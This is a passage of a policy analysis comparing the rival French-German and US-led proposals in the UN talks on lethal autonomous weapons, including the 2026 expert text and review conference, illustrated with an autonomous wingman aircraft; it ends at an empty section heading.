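|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4 | November 2017 | France, Germany | No | No |
| CCW/GGE.1/2021/WP.5 | 27 September 2021 | France, Germany | No | No |
| CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.7 | 9 August 2022 | Finland, France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | No | Yes |
| CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.3 | 2024 | Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Norway | Yes | No |
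| CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.4, on the "human element" | 2025 | All the sponsors of the 2022 and 2024 papers | Yes | Yes |

A country's missing signature on one of these papers is weak evidence that it disagreed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* recorded that Spain and Italy both expressed support for the two-tier approach in November 2023, after the paper that Spain signed and before the one that Italy signed. The two groups of sponsors then came together on the 2025 paper.

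Spain has set out its position in these joint papers. In 2022 it supported banning weapons completely outside human control and regulating the others, and a year later it spoke in favour of addressing the subject within the CCW. In September 2025 it joined France, Germany and Italy in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations. Spain is therefore committed to the same principles as its former fighter partners. The 2022 text would let a Spanish commander set limits for a wingman in advance, but it does not indicate whether Spain would allow this.

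### The weapons in the banned tier

In the 2022 paper, the seven sponsors proposed that states should not develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The list does not include selling them, although the French ethics committee wanted to refuse exports too.

The word "completely" makes this test very narrow. A government could argue that a weapon is not banned if a commander chose when to launch it, or if somebody could switch it off. The word "and" is also unclear, because the sponsors do not explain whether the ban covers only weapons outside both human control and the chain of command. Almost any wingman that takes off from an air base on an officer's orders has some connection to a chain of command.

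The German coalition agreement of late 2021 also uses the word "completely". France and Germany had used it in their joint paper of 27 September, the day after the German election. The coalition parties may have taken it from the paper, though they have not said so.

The sponsors also recognised that weapons which cannot comply with international law are "de facto prohibited", an odd phrase, since the law itself prohibits their use. This prohibition covers different weapons from the ban on those outside human control. A wingman that could not tell a bomber from an airliner, for example, might be unlawful to use in busy airspace even if a person supervised its whole flight. The sponsors treated this prohibition as a restatement of existing law and wrote only the test of human control into the new commitment.

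### The rules for the regulated tier

States could develop and use other lethal weapons with autonomous functions only if they complied with international law, kept appropriate human control, preserved human responsibility and reduced the risks of accidents and misuse. The 2022 paper divides human control into duties at successive stages of a weapon's life.

1. During development, engineers test whether the weapon is reliable and predictable, and lawyers review it.
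2. Before a mission, people set rules of engagement and a precise framework. It includes the objective, the type of targets, and limits of time and area.
3. During use, people judge distinction, proportionality and precautions, and take "critical decisions over the use of force". They must approve any substantial change to the mission, have communication links and be able to deactivate the weapon, "unless technically not feasible".

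The responsibility rules also require training, a responsible chain of command and procedures for reporting violations. States would review attacks afterwards where possible, investigate credible allegations against their forces and prosecute suspected grave breaches.

The requirement to get approval for changes would affect a wingman most. If the bomber flew out of the marked area, the wingman would need approval to follow it, and would have to let it go if nobody could answer. But the sponsors did not define which changes are "substantial" enough to need approval. Adding crewed fighters to the target list surely counts, but extending the mission from ten minutes to eleven may not. Software that extended it a minute at a time could eventually make a large change without approval.

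The paper does not expressly limit the scale of an attack. Its list of mission limits is open-ended, so a commander could add a maximum number of shots but would not have to. An order to attack a type of bomber for ten minutes might permit one missile or every missile on board, and the lack of a limit would matter much more with twelve wingmen than with one.

It is also unclear what the "critical decisions" are. A person might have to approve each target, or might only have to choose the target type, area and time. The second reading is more likely, because a commander who approved every target would have less need to define a target type beforehand. That reading also fits the French committee's opinion, which allows software to carry out an engagement within set limits.

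The exception "unless technically not feasible" is sensible for missiles that cannot be switched off in flight. But a government could also build a wingman for missions under jamming, let it keep attacking after the link failed, and say that deactivation was not feasible. The proposal would be stricter if it required the wingman to stop attacking when it lost its link.

### How much control is sufficient

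France and Germany have not used a consistent term. They wrote "appropriate/sufficient" human control in 2021, but the 2022 paper has only "appropriate". France (2024) prefers "sufficient" in its national papers, including its submission to the UN Secretary-General. None of these texts sets a threshold, such as how many seconds an operator must have or how many targets one approval may cover. The sponsors describe control by listing what people must understand, decide and be able to do.

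Foreseeability is the most demanding item on that list. The 2022 text requires commanders and operators to know enough about a weapon to predict its behaviour and explain afterwards what it did. A pilot who knew only that the software was usually right would not meet this standard. A strict reading might exclude much of the software that recognises aircraft, because it uses machine learning. The French ethics committee noted that people often cannot make sense of the correlations behind machine-learning results. The sponsors probably wanted people to be able to explain the weapon's behaviour rather than every calculation, but they did not say so.

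Some accounts of the two-tier approach make the ban sound broader than the one the seven sponsors proposed. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the SPD, wrote that by early 2023 many countries agreed on prohibiting weapons that did not allow sufficient human control. The sponsors would ban only weapons that allow no human control, so their ban would not cover a weapon over which people have some control, but too little.

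States would promise to use weapons in the regulated tier only under appropriate human control. A state that kept this promise could not use a weapon with too little control, even if the weapon escaped the ban, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But a state could excuse itself more easily than under the ban, because each government would decide whether control of its own weapons was appropriate, and could do so in secret.

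### Moving a wingman from one tier to the other

The wingman that hunts one type of bomber for ten minutes belongs in the regulated tier even if jamming cuts its link straight after the order, as long as its software can't alter the target type, area or time. A commander has limited what it can do, and it stops attacking when the time runs out. It might still fail that tier's conditions, for example if nobody had tested it against airliners.

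If the wingman's software could rewrite those limits, the original order would no longer confine the aircraft. With the link down, nobody could approve a new target or stop the attack. This wingman should fall in the banned tier, and it would under the French committee's definition, which depends on whether a weapon can change its own rules. The 2022 paper does not include that definition, so a government could argue that the aircraft was not "completely" outside human control because an officer had ordered it to take off. Adding the French definition would make this argument much harder.

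However, the French definition causes confusion elsewhere. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' working draft, uses a definition close to the usual one, which covers both versions of the wingman. A French diplomat could therefore reject autonomous weapons, as France defines them, while France built a weapon that the draft would count as autonomous.

### The case for two tiers

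The best argument for the proposal is that it regulates weapons governments are building. A treaty banning every weapon that can choose its own targets would cover the Phalanx gun, and governments whose navies rely on that gun would almost certainly reject the treaty. Because the CCW works by consensus, their refusal would leave all such weapons without new international rules. A narrow ban gives these governments less to object to, and the second tier adds limits on time, area and targets that no article of existing law sets out for these weapons.

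This two-part structure has attracted wide support. The European Union (2024) backed it, and campaigners recognise it in the UN draft. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* identifies both positive obligations and a prohibition in the draft's rules on human control. France and Germany can fairly claim to have helped turn a general principle into text that other countries can negotiate.

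France and Germany have also moved beyond the 2017 declaration. France (2024) suggested that the instrument might be an additional protocol to the CCW, which would bind the states that joined it. France's *Working Paper* (2024) argued that finishing the work within the CCW offers the best chance of an effective framework.

### Banning what nobody wants

Campaigners object that the first tier bans weapons no armed force wants. Article 36 warned that the shared label "two-tier" can hide wide differences between proposals, and used the 2022 paper as an example. Other proposals with the same structure would also prohibit weapons that target people directly, which the French and German version would not do.

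French sources strongly support the objection. The 2020 report to the Assemblée nationale states in a heading that a fully autonomous lethal weapon is of no operational interest to the armed forces. The ethics committee observed that official French definitions describe weapons that are extremely autonomous and do not yet exist. A government gives up very little by renouncing a weapon that does not exist and that its officers would not use.

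One reply is that states can most easily agree on a ban before anyone depends on the weapon. CCW members did this in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies had used them widely. The ethics committee also thought that a hostile state or terrorist group might one day want fully autonomous weapons, and its remark that commanders might find it useful to exceed the limits suggests that the temptation could arise in France too. But blinding lasers are easier to define than weapons "completely" outside human control, and a ban on the latter gives a government much more room to argue that its own weapon isn't covered.

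The proposal's second tier, which regulates weapons that are not banned, would restrict wingmen more than the ban itself. It would forbid a wingman whose operators could not predict its behaviour, even if the aircraft was not completely outside human control. Campaigners can rightly answer that a ban on a category of weapons is easier to enforce than a condition each state applies to itself, so the proposal would be more convincing if its sponsors added examples of weapons that fail the second tier. Stop Killer Robots reported that at a later session the group led by France and Germany submitted no revised proposal, while a range of states asked for clearer prohibitions.

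At that session, two of the sponsors, Norway and the Netherlands, wanted to drop the word "lethal". This would help with wingmen, because a government might otherwise claim that an aircraft permitted to attack only drones or unattended radars was not a lethal weapon. Such an aircraft could carry the same missile and make the same mistakes as one sent against crewed aircraft.

### Whether existing law is enough

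Some military powers instead object that no new rules are necessary. PAX quotes the record of a 2018 meeting in which at least one participant argued that further legal measures were unnecessary because the law of armed conflict already applied in full. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists this option alongside a treaty and a political declaration. Britain long held a similar view and later joined the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada in rival proposals that stay closer to existing law.

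The objection has some force because the two-tier text relies heavily on that law. If a weapon cannot distinguish an airliner from a bomber, commanders are already prohibited from using it where it would have to tell them apart. New wording could also create confusion if states argued over whether "appropriate control" meant something different from their existing duties.

Norway agrees that existing law limits autonomous weapons, but wants the new instrument to clarify those limits in a form suitable for a binding treaty. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria argued that states had developed the law through earlier agreements to address humanitarian concerns, that nothing forbids them from doing so again, and that it is their job to do so.

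Supporters of new rules can give a more practical answer by pointing to wingmen. Existing law does not expressly require a person to approve a change of target type during a mission, so two air forces could program the same aircraft differently. The two-tier text would at least bar software in both air forces from making a substantial change by itself. The air forces could still disagree about what "substantial" means, and the 2026 review conference left open whether any such rule would be binding.

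## The joint proposals by the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada

The United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Canada have submitted joint proposals to the UN talks that rival the two-tier text from France and Germany. They want states to set out how the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, and to adopt good practices for following it. A commander could set a wingman's limits in advance under either approach. The main difference is that the two-tier text would make human control a separate duty, while the joint proposals treat it as one of several ways to obey the law.

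### Two papers and a growing list of sponsors

The six governments' first paper, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), gathers conclusions that the Group of Governmental Experts had already accepted by consensus and adds advice on testing, training and legal reviews. The advice is voluntary, since states would only "intend to" follow it "as appropriate". The governments thought the advice might be particularly relevant when an operator activates a weapon without first identifying any of its targets and relies on software to select and engage them. A wingman ordered to attack any bomber of a given type would be operating this way.

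The second paper, *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is set out like a short treaty, with a preamble and seven articles. The same six governments sponsored the version of 13 March 2023, and Poland joined later. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Poland among the seven sponsors of the second revision, and the United States also named it in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The passages that American officials quoted in that submission differ only slightly in wording from the March text. More countries signed when the group resubmitted the articles, according to Reaching Critical Will's records for 2024 and 2025.

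| Document | Date | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.2 (principles and good practices) | 8 August 2022 | Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United States |
| CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.1 (draft articles) | 13 March 2023 | The same six |
| CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.4/Rev.2 (draft articles) | 2023, after 13 March | The six and Poland |
| CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.10 (draft articles) | 2024 | The seven, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania |
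| CCW/GGE.1/2025/WP.7 (draft articles) | 2025 | The ten and Czechia |

The 2022 paper is dated ten days after the experts' last session that year, so the sponsors had presumably circulated it earlier.

### Which weapons the articles would rule out

The draft articles define an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further intervention by an operator. The American directive's definition includes only selecting and engaging. The extra verb could matter for wingmen, which may rely on other aircraft to identify targets, as the MQ-28 relied on a Super Hornet in its missile test. If a later MQ-28 could not identify aircraft but chose by itself which tracks to attack once others had marked them as hostile, it would probably be autonomous under the directive but arguably not under the articles. The experts' working draft of December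 2025 uses the same three verbs, according to the GGE on LAWS, so this ambiguity could survive in any text the UN talks produce.

Article 1 is aimed at weapons that nobody could use lawfully. States must not design an autonomous weapon to target or terrorise civilians, to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. They may develop other autonomous weapons only if it is possible to anticipate and control their effects as far as distinction and proportionality require.

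The article does not specify who or what must control the effects, so a boundary in a wingman's software could be enough, even if no operator was in contact with the aircraft. Whether the wingman complied would also depend on where it flew, as in the Australian example of software that confused bombers with airliners.

The word "invariably" makes the ban narrow. It would not cover a weapon that caused excessive harm in half its attacks, though such a weapon might still fail the requirement on foreseeable effects. Beyond these rules, the articles would leave each commander to decide whether a particular attack was lawful.

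### What a commander would have to do

The remaining articles on the use of force would apply to the earlier example of a ten-minute order to attack bombers. Article 3 requires the commander to intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, or to deny the enemy a place that is itself a military objective. The word "potential" covers bombers that no sensor has yet found. The software must also recognise the bombers with "adequate reliability", but the sponsors give no figure.

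Article 4 forbids the commander to give the order after concluding that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The commander should consider whether civilians are likely to be in the area during those ten minutes, how many bombers the wingman might meet, how well its software performs and how much danger each attack would create. This assessment covers the whole operation, and the article does not require the commander to repeat it before every shot.

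Article 5 requires the commander to work out which precautions are feasible. These may include changing the time or place of the attack, giving a warning, choosing a smaller weapon or monitoring the wingman. Monitoring is therefore only an option, and the articles do not require the aircraft to stop attacking if it loses its link. Under Article 5, commanders may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon because it could be the more careful choice. A government could cite this to argue for giving software more of the decision.

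Article 2 also allows combatants to rely on software to identify, select or engage targets if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on the software's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. Taking urgency into account is realistic, since someone defending a Wedgetail against a missile cannot make the same checks as someone planning an attack for the next day. But people are also most likely to accept a wrong classification when the situation is urgent, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

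Article 6 lists measures to keep people accountable, including a responsible chain of human command, training, rules of engagement, understandable controls, and reports and investigations when something goes wrong. Together with the testing and legal reviews in Article 1, these measures closely resemble Australia's chain of safeguards.

### Human judgment without a duty of human control

The phrase "human judgement" appears in an annex of the experts' earlier conclusions, but not in any of the seven articles. One of those conclusions, from a 2019 report, calls human judgment "essential" to lawful use. The 2022 paper uses several neighbouring sentences from that report but omits this one, keeping a weaker sentence that says human beings must make "certain judgements in good faith". Neither the 2022 paper nor the articles include the American directive's requirement for "appropriate levels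 of human judgment".

The sponsors have not explained these omissions. They may have been unable to agree on a phrase, since Britain uses the term "context-appropriate human involvement" and Japan uses "meaningful human involvement". They could all accept a list of decisions that existing law requires commanders to make.

The draft articles still require human judgment. Only a person can intend to strike a military objective or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the articles require, because the law binds people and states, not machines. But this judgment is a means of obeying the law, so a commander who had made it properly would have no further duty to approve a target, watch the wingman or be able to recall it.

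Article 7 confirms that the sponsors want to restate existing law, as it provides that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". Even Article 1's strict wording on design would therefore add no duty, although it gives engineers more detailed guidance than the general rules of armed conflict do.

### The two texts compared

The 2024 American submission described the draft articles as following the "two-tier approach" because they separate weapons that are unlawful by nature from weapons that states may use under conditions. The label is accurate, but it hides how much the articles differ from the text by France, Germany and their partners.

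| | Draft articles, 2023 | French and German two-tier text, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the ban | Whether anyone could ever use the weapon lawfully | Whether it operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command |
| Human role | Commanders judge the attack; monitoring is one possible precaution | People keep appropriate control and take critical decisions |
| Changes during a mission | No separate requirement for approval | People must approve substantial changes |
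| Legal form | A clarification that creates no obligation | New commitments, which France later suggested putting in a protocol |
| Targeting of people | No ban on targeting combatants; a ban on designing weapons to target civilians | No separate ban on targeting people |

The row on changes during a mission would affect wingmen most. If the software could add the bombers' escorting fighters to its target list, a commander who knew of and accepted this ability might comply with the draft articles, because the fighters would also be lawful targets. Under the two-tier text, a person would have to approve the addition if it was a substantial change.

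The two bans differ less in practice than in wording. Article 1 would prohibit a wingman built to shoot down airliners even if an operator watched it throughout, while the two-tier text would rely on existing law to prohibit it. The French and German ban would apply to very few wingmen.

### The sponsors' case

The United States makes the fullest case for the articles in its 2024 submission. It argues that existing law already prohibits and regulates the use of autonomous weapons, so the experts should first clarify how that law applies and then look for gaps, rather than start with a treaty. It adds that armed forces have used weapons such as Phalanx for decades without legal controversy, which suggests that selecting targets by software is not unlawful in itself.

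This is sensible advice on where to begin, but it is less helpful once the experts have found a gap, because a text that creates no obligations cannot fill one. The long use of Phalanx is also weak evidence about wingmen, because a gun that shoots at missiles approaching its own ship encounters far fewer civilians than an aircraft searching for targets over a large area.

American officials also argue that fixed rules on control could lead to civilian deaths. They distinguish control from judgment, as they do when defending the directive. An operator who reflexively approves every strike the software recommends has control but exercises little judgment. Conversely, the US Air Force has a system that takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground and returns it once the danger has passed. The system has helped to prevent crashes, so taking control away from people can sometimes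 better achieve what they intend.

The officials also fear that new restrictions would discourage "smart" weapons and leave armed forces using "dumb" ones. Software can combine data from several sensors to recognise a target more accurately, or help a weapon hit a particular part of it. Better information may also let commanders wait before they order a strike. A wingman could give them more time because it has no crew whose safety would force an early decision.

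These examples are weak arguments against a rule that a person must select each target, because a wingman's software could still break off an attack under that rule if it detected an airliner. A wingman whose communications are jammed is a harder case for critics, because waiting for approval means letting a bomber through.

Supporters can also argue that good practice spreads faster than treaties. The United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by May 2024. By then, the UN experts had been working since 2017 without producing an instrument. The declaration's measures include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which the draft articles do not require. Australia has also convened expert meetings on weapons reviews. *Progressing the Legal Review of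 Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) covers the third.

But an endorsement is quick partly because it commits a government to little. It does not prove that an air force has changed how it tests or uses a weapon. The United States also weakened the argument about speed when it proposed in November 2026 to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which cited NPR. The review conference settled on two years instead, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

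### The critics' answer

The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of armed conflict, argues that existing law may not hold without new binding rules. It warned in March that armed forces were loosening constraints on where they use autonomous weapons and what they target with them. Together with swarms and the use of AI in targeting, this could erode the law's current limits. The concern is well founded for the joint proposals, which rely on terms such as "adequate reliability" and "urgency". If several air forces accept low reliability, others may come to treat it as normal.

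In a working paper for the UN experts, the International Committee of the Red Cross also recommended two limits that the draft articles lack. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". Under the second limit, a wingman could attack a bomber, which is military by nature, but not a civilian lorry that had become a lawful target because soldiers were using it. The sponsors can reply that this would protect some enemy supplies. But the software would not have to determine how someone is using an ordinary vehicle, which is much harder than recognising a type of aircraft.

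The two sides disagree less about human control than their slogans suggest. Both cite the statement in the experts' 2023 report that control over weapon systems is needed to comply with the law. American officials add that software can provide this control. The ICRC wants the principle to guide how a treaty is drafted and interpreted, even if the treaty does not explicitly require "human control". The ICRC could therefore accept a treaty without the phrase if the treaty's limits on targets, time and place were binding.

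The campaign group Article 36 objects to the word "lethal" in the draft articles' definition because death is a possible outcome of using any weapon, not a characteristic of one. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms, makes a similar point and adds that autonomous weapons can also damage property. The sponsors could delete the word without changing any of their seven articles.

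### How far the sponsors agree

Japan's national position is stricter than the draft articles it signed. Japan, like Britain, has renounced fully autonomous lethal weapons, but neither the articles nor American policy does so. Japan and Britain each decide how much human involvement is enough, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. Even so, Japan's reviewers could refuse a wingman that the articles would permit.

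The sponsors have also differed over how to use the UN. A General Assembly committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, and none of the seven sponsors voted against it or abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Australia still opposed a binding instrument, and opposed negotiating one outside the CCW, in the submissions that Stop Killer Robots (2024) surveyed.

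By 2025 the United States often stood apart from the rest. On 12 May, the Australian Mission to the United Nations (2025) praised the experts' progress on behalf of 21 countries, including France, Germany, Italy and every sponsor of the draft articles except the United States. In December the United States voted against a resolution on military AI that none of the other sponsors opposed (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). That resolution mainly arranged further discussions, so the vote is better evidence of American impatience with the UN than of a new dispute over human control. The group still resubmitted the draft articles that year, with the United States among the eleven sponsors.

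The sponsors do not appear to have published a joint paper in 2026, but several still preferred a non-binding result. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for negotiations on binding rules, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. GCAP's partners were divided on that call. They had also been divided on the texts, with Britain and Japan sponsoring the draft articles and Italy sponsoring the two-tier approach.

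After the November conference, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, also relaying the Guardian, listed Britain, Japan and South Korea among countries that wanted a non-binding agreement. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* also lists France and Germany, which conflicts with their call in October. The list is more credible for Britain, Japan and South Korea, which sponsored the draft articles and whose preference had not changed since 2023.

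## Whether limits should be legally binding

Governments at the UN talks disagree about both the content of any new limits and their legal form. Some want a treaty that would bind its members to agreed limits on autonomous weapons. Others would accept written limits only as voluntary commitments. A third group thinks existing law is enough. Russia took this position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

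For three years, the Group of Governmental Experts had put off deciding whether limits should be legally binding. Its mandate left the legal nature of the text open, so governments that would never sign a treaty could still help write it.

### The text of 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stopped the clock that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The UN's transcripts of the debate are automatic and unofficial, but they show who supported several of the changes.

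The working definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put on record before the adoption that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function but had not adopted them.

The definition makes an exception for a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined this group themselves, such as a particular formation. A category of targets from which the software chooses what to attack does not qualify. A wingman sent against four identified fighters could therefore fall outside the definition, but one sent to attack any bomber of a given type for ten minutes would fall inside it.

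The American directive makes the same distinction, but the French definition of a fully autonomous weapon does not. It is unclear how the exception fits with a test of capability, because the same aircraft could attack four identified fighters in the morning and hunt for bombers in the afternoon without any change in its capabilities.

The prohibitions are modest. Human Rights Watch describes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). That is closer to the test in the American-led draft articles than to the French and German ban on weapons completely outside human control. The ICRC (2026) had asked for more, including a ban on targeting people directly.

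### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

Earlier drafts required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that in January the chair moved this phrase from the section on existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. Some observers wanted it strengthened so that people would always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

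In the final week the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records substantial reasons from the delegates who wanted the change. Israel objected that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people could also exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain supported the new order because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls armed forces use. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human.

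Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the original wording but were willing to compromise. Greece accepted the new word order because the draft still made clear that humans exercise control. But the word "human" now describes only the judgement, which makes it easier to argue that a boundary in a wingman's software is a form of control.

It is less clear who first asked to remove "context-appropriate". The idea remained at first in a separate paragraph of the chair's proposal, and Canada wanted to keep that paragraph.

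| Subject | Earlier drafts | September 2026 | Who sought the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | The chair proposed it; Britain and Israel supported it |
| Applicable law | International law generally | International law applicable in armed conflict, in the chair's summary | The United States proposed a change; Britain and Canada supported it |
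| Legal reviews | A recommendation, according to observers in January | A paragraph using "must", according to Turkey | Observers had asked for an obligation |
| Design and development; ethics | Mentioned | Removed | Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those who weakened the text |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Mentioned in some drafts | Removed | The same |

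Ireland proposed requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout a weapon's operation, which would have mattered more to wingmen than the order of the words. An aircraft that kept attacking after losing its link would have had difficulty meeting that standard. Singapore replied that the proposal implied constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The chair's later summary of the adopted text does not include this requirement.

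The ICRC agreed with France, Switzerland, Ireland and others that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. It did not ask for constant control, but it wanted the measures for controlling those effects to be compulsory, whereas Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC also joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking the chair to restore a reference to the number of engagements. For a wingman, that could mean a limit on how many aircraft it may attack on one order.

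Turkey joined the consensus only after recording how it read the text. It said "must" restated duties states already had, and that nothing in the text required constant direct human control. It also said the text allowed autonomous functions within mission limits a person had authorised. If other governments read the text the same way, it permits the ten-minute order.

In den Bosch called the outcome "monumental", while Austria told the preparatory meeting that it was well below expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Both assessments can be right, since the experts had never before agreed on so much text, but did so partly by removing what the most reluctant governments disliked.

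### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had been growing before the conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but decisions require consensus.

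The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed completing negotiations on a binding treaty within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Guardian attributed the failure of the talks to Russian objections, which an all-night session did not overcome. The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

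The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Under the compromise wording of the English mandate, states are therefore "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The experts have two years to do so and will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, which could be a binding protocol, A News reported.

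Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, the Los Angeles Times reported. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate goes further than the old one, under which the experts could write only elements. But any government that blocked negotiations in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

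### How the eight governments voted and spoke

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, so its votes show government positions that the consensus process in Geneva hides. Its 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and its 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) went further, referring to completing the experts' work "with a view to future negotiations".

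| | Ready to negotiate, September 2025 | Votes in 2023 and 2024 | Vote in 2025 | Reported position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No | For | For | None reported; had earlier opposed a binding instrument |
| Britain | No | For | For | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
| Italy | Yes | For | For | Called for binding rules in October |
| Japan | No | For | For | Preferred a non-binding agreement |
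| France | Yes | For | For | Called for binding rules in October; one November report lists it as preferring a non-binding agreement |
| Germany | Yes | For | For | The same as France |
| Spain | Yes | For | For | None reported separately |
| United States | No | For | Against | Opposed the plan for binding rules |

Australia, Britain and Japan supported all three resolutions without joining the states that were ready to negotiate, so a vote in favour was not a promise to sign a treaty. The statement that 42 states made in September 2025 was also cautious. They called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations on an instrument", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, and an instrument need not be binding. In October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, made a clearer call by asking for binding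 rules.

In autumn 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee approved another resolution, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. That total does not show how any of these eight governments voted.

All three former FCAS partners were ready to negotiate in 2025, but among the GCAP partners only Italy was. Britain told the preparatory meeting that any new mandate should have broad support and preserve the consensus, which leaves it free to sign a treaty later without arguing for one now.

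### What a binding text would change for a wingman

A protocol based on the September text would probably not prohibit any wingman that these governments have announced. Most of the governments already promise some human role, and the text seems to let a commander exercise that role through limits set before take-off. The MQ-28 tests, in which an operator authorised each release, would comply easily.

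The protocol would have more effect on states' definitions and weapons reviews than on the aircraft themselves. Britain, which has refused to define autonomous weapons, would have to work with a definition that covers a wingman choosing which of several bombers to attack. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I. If it joined the new protocol, and the paragraph on legal reviews kept the word "must", its weapons reviews would become a treaty obligation.

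Other governments would still find it hard to verify compliance with a binding limit. A wingman that waits for human approval before releasing a weapon looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval. Records of who authorised what, and when, would be the best evidence after an attack. The September text would have been more useful for checking compliance if it had kept its reference to traceability.

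For wingmen, a treaty's content matters at least as much as its legal force. A binding duty to exercise "control and human judgment" could restrict an air force less than a voluntary promise that a person will decide every weapons release. The US Air Force has made that promise, while the US government opposes a treaty.

### The case that a treaty would bind successors and rivals

Promises about human control have proved easy to drop. Germany's coalition left the aim of outlawing autonomous weapons out of the foreign and defence chapters of its 2025 agreement. British officials were reported in 2026 to be considering looser rules on who chooses targets. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions under one president, then voted against the next resolution under another. None of these governments had to ask another country's permission or give notice.

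A CCW protocol would be harder to abandon. Under Article 9 of the convention, a state that withdraws remains bound for a year or, if it is at war when the year ends, until the war is over. A government could therefore not accept limits on its wingmen in peacetime and drop them in the first week of fighting, when a commander facing heavy jamming would most want to be free of them.

Supporters also hope to influence rivals. They take some encouragement from the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which Russia, China and the United States all eventually joined. But several armies are already building autonomous weapons, and some may have used them. A treaty might still affect states that buy weapons rather than design them. If most potential customers had accepted limits, a manufacturer would have a commercial reason to build those limits into its aircraft.

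### The case that it would bind only the scrupulous

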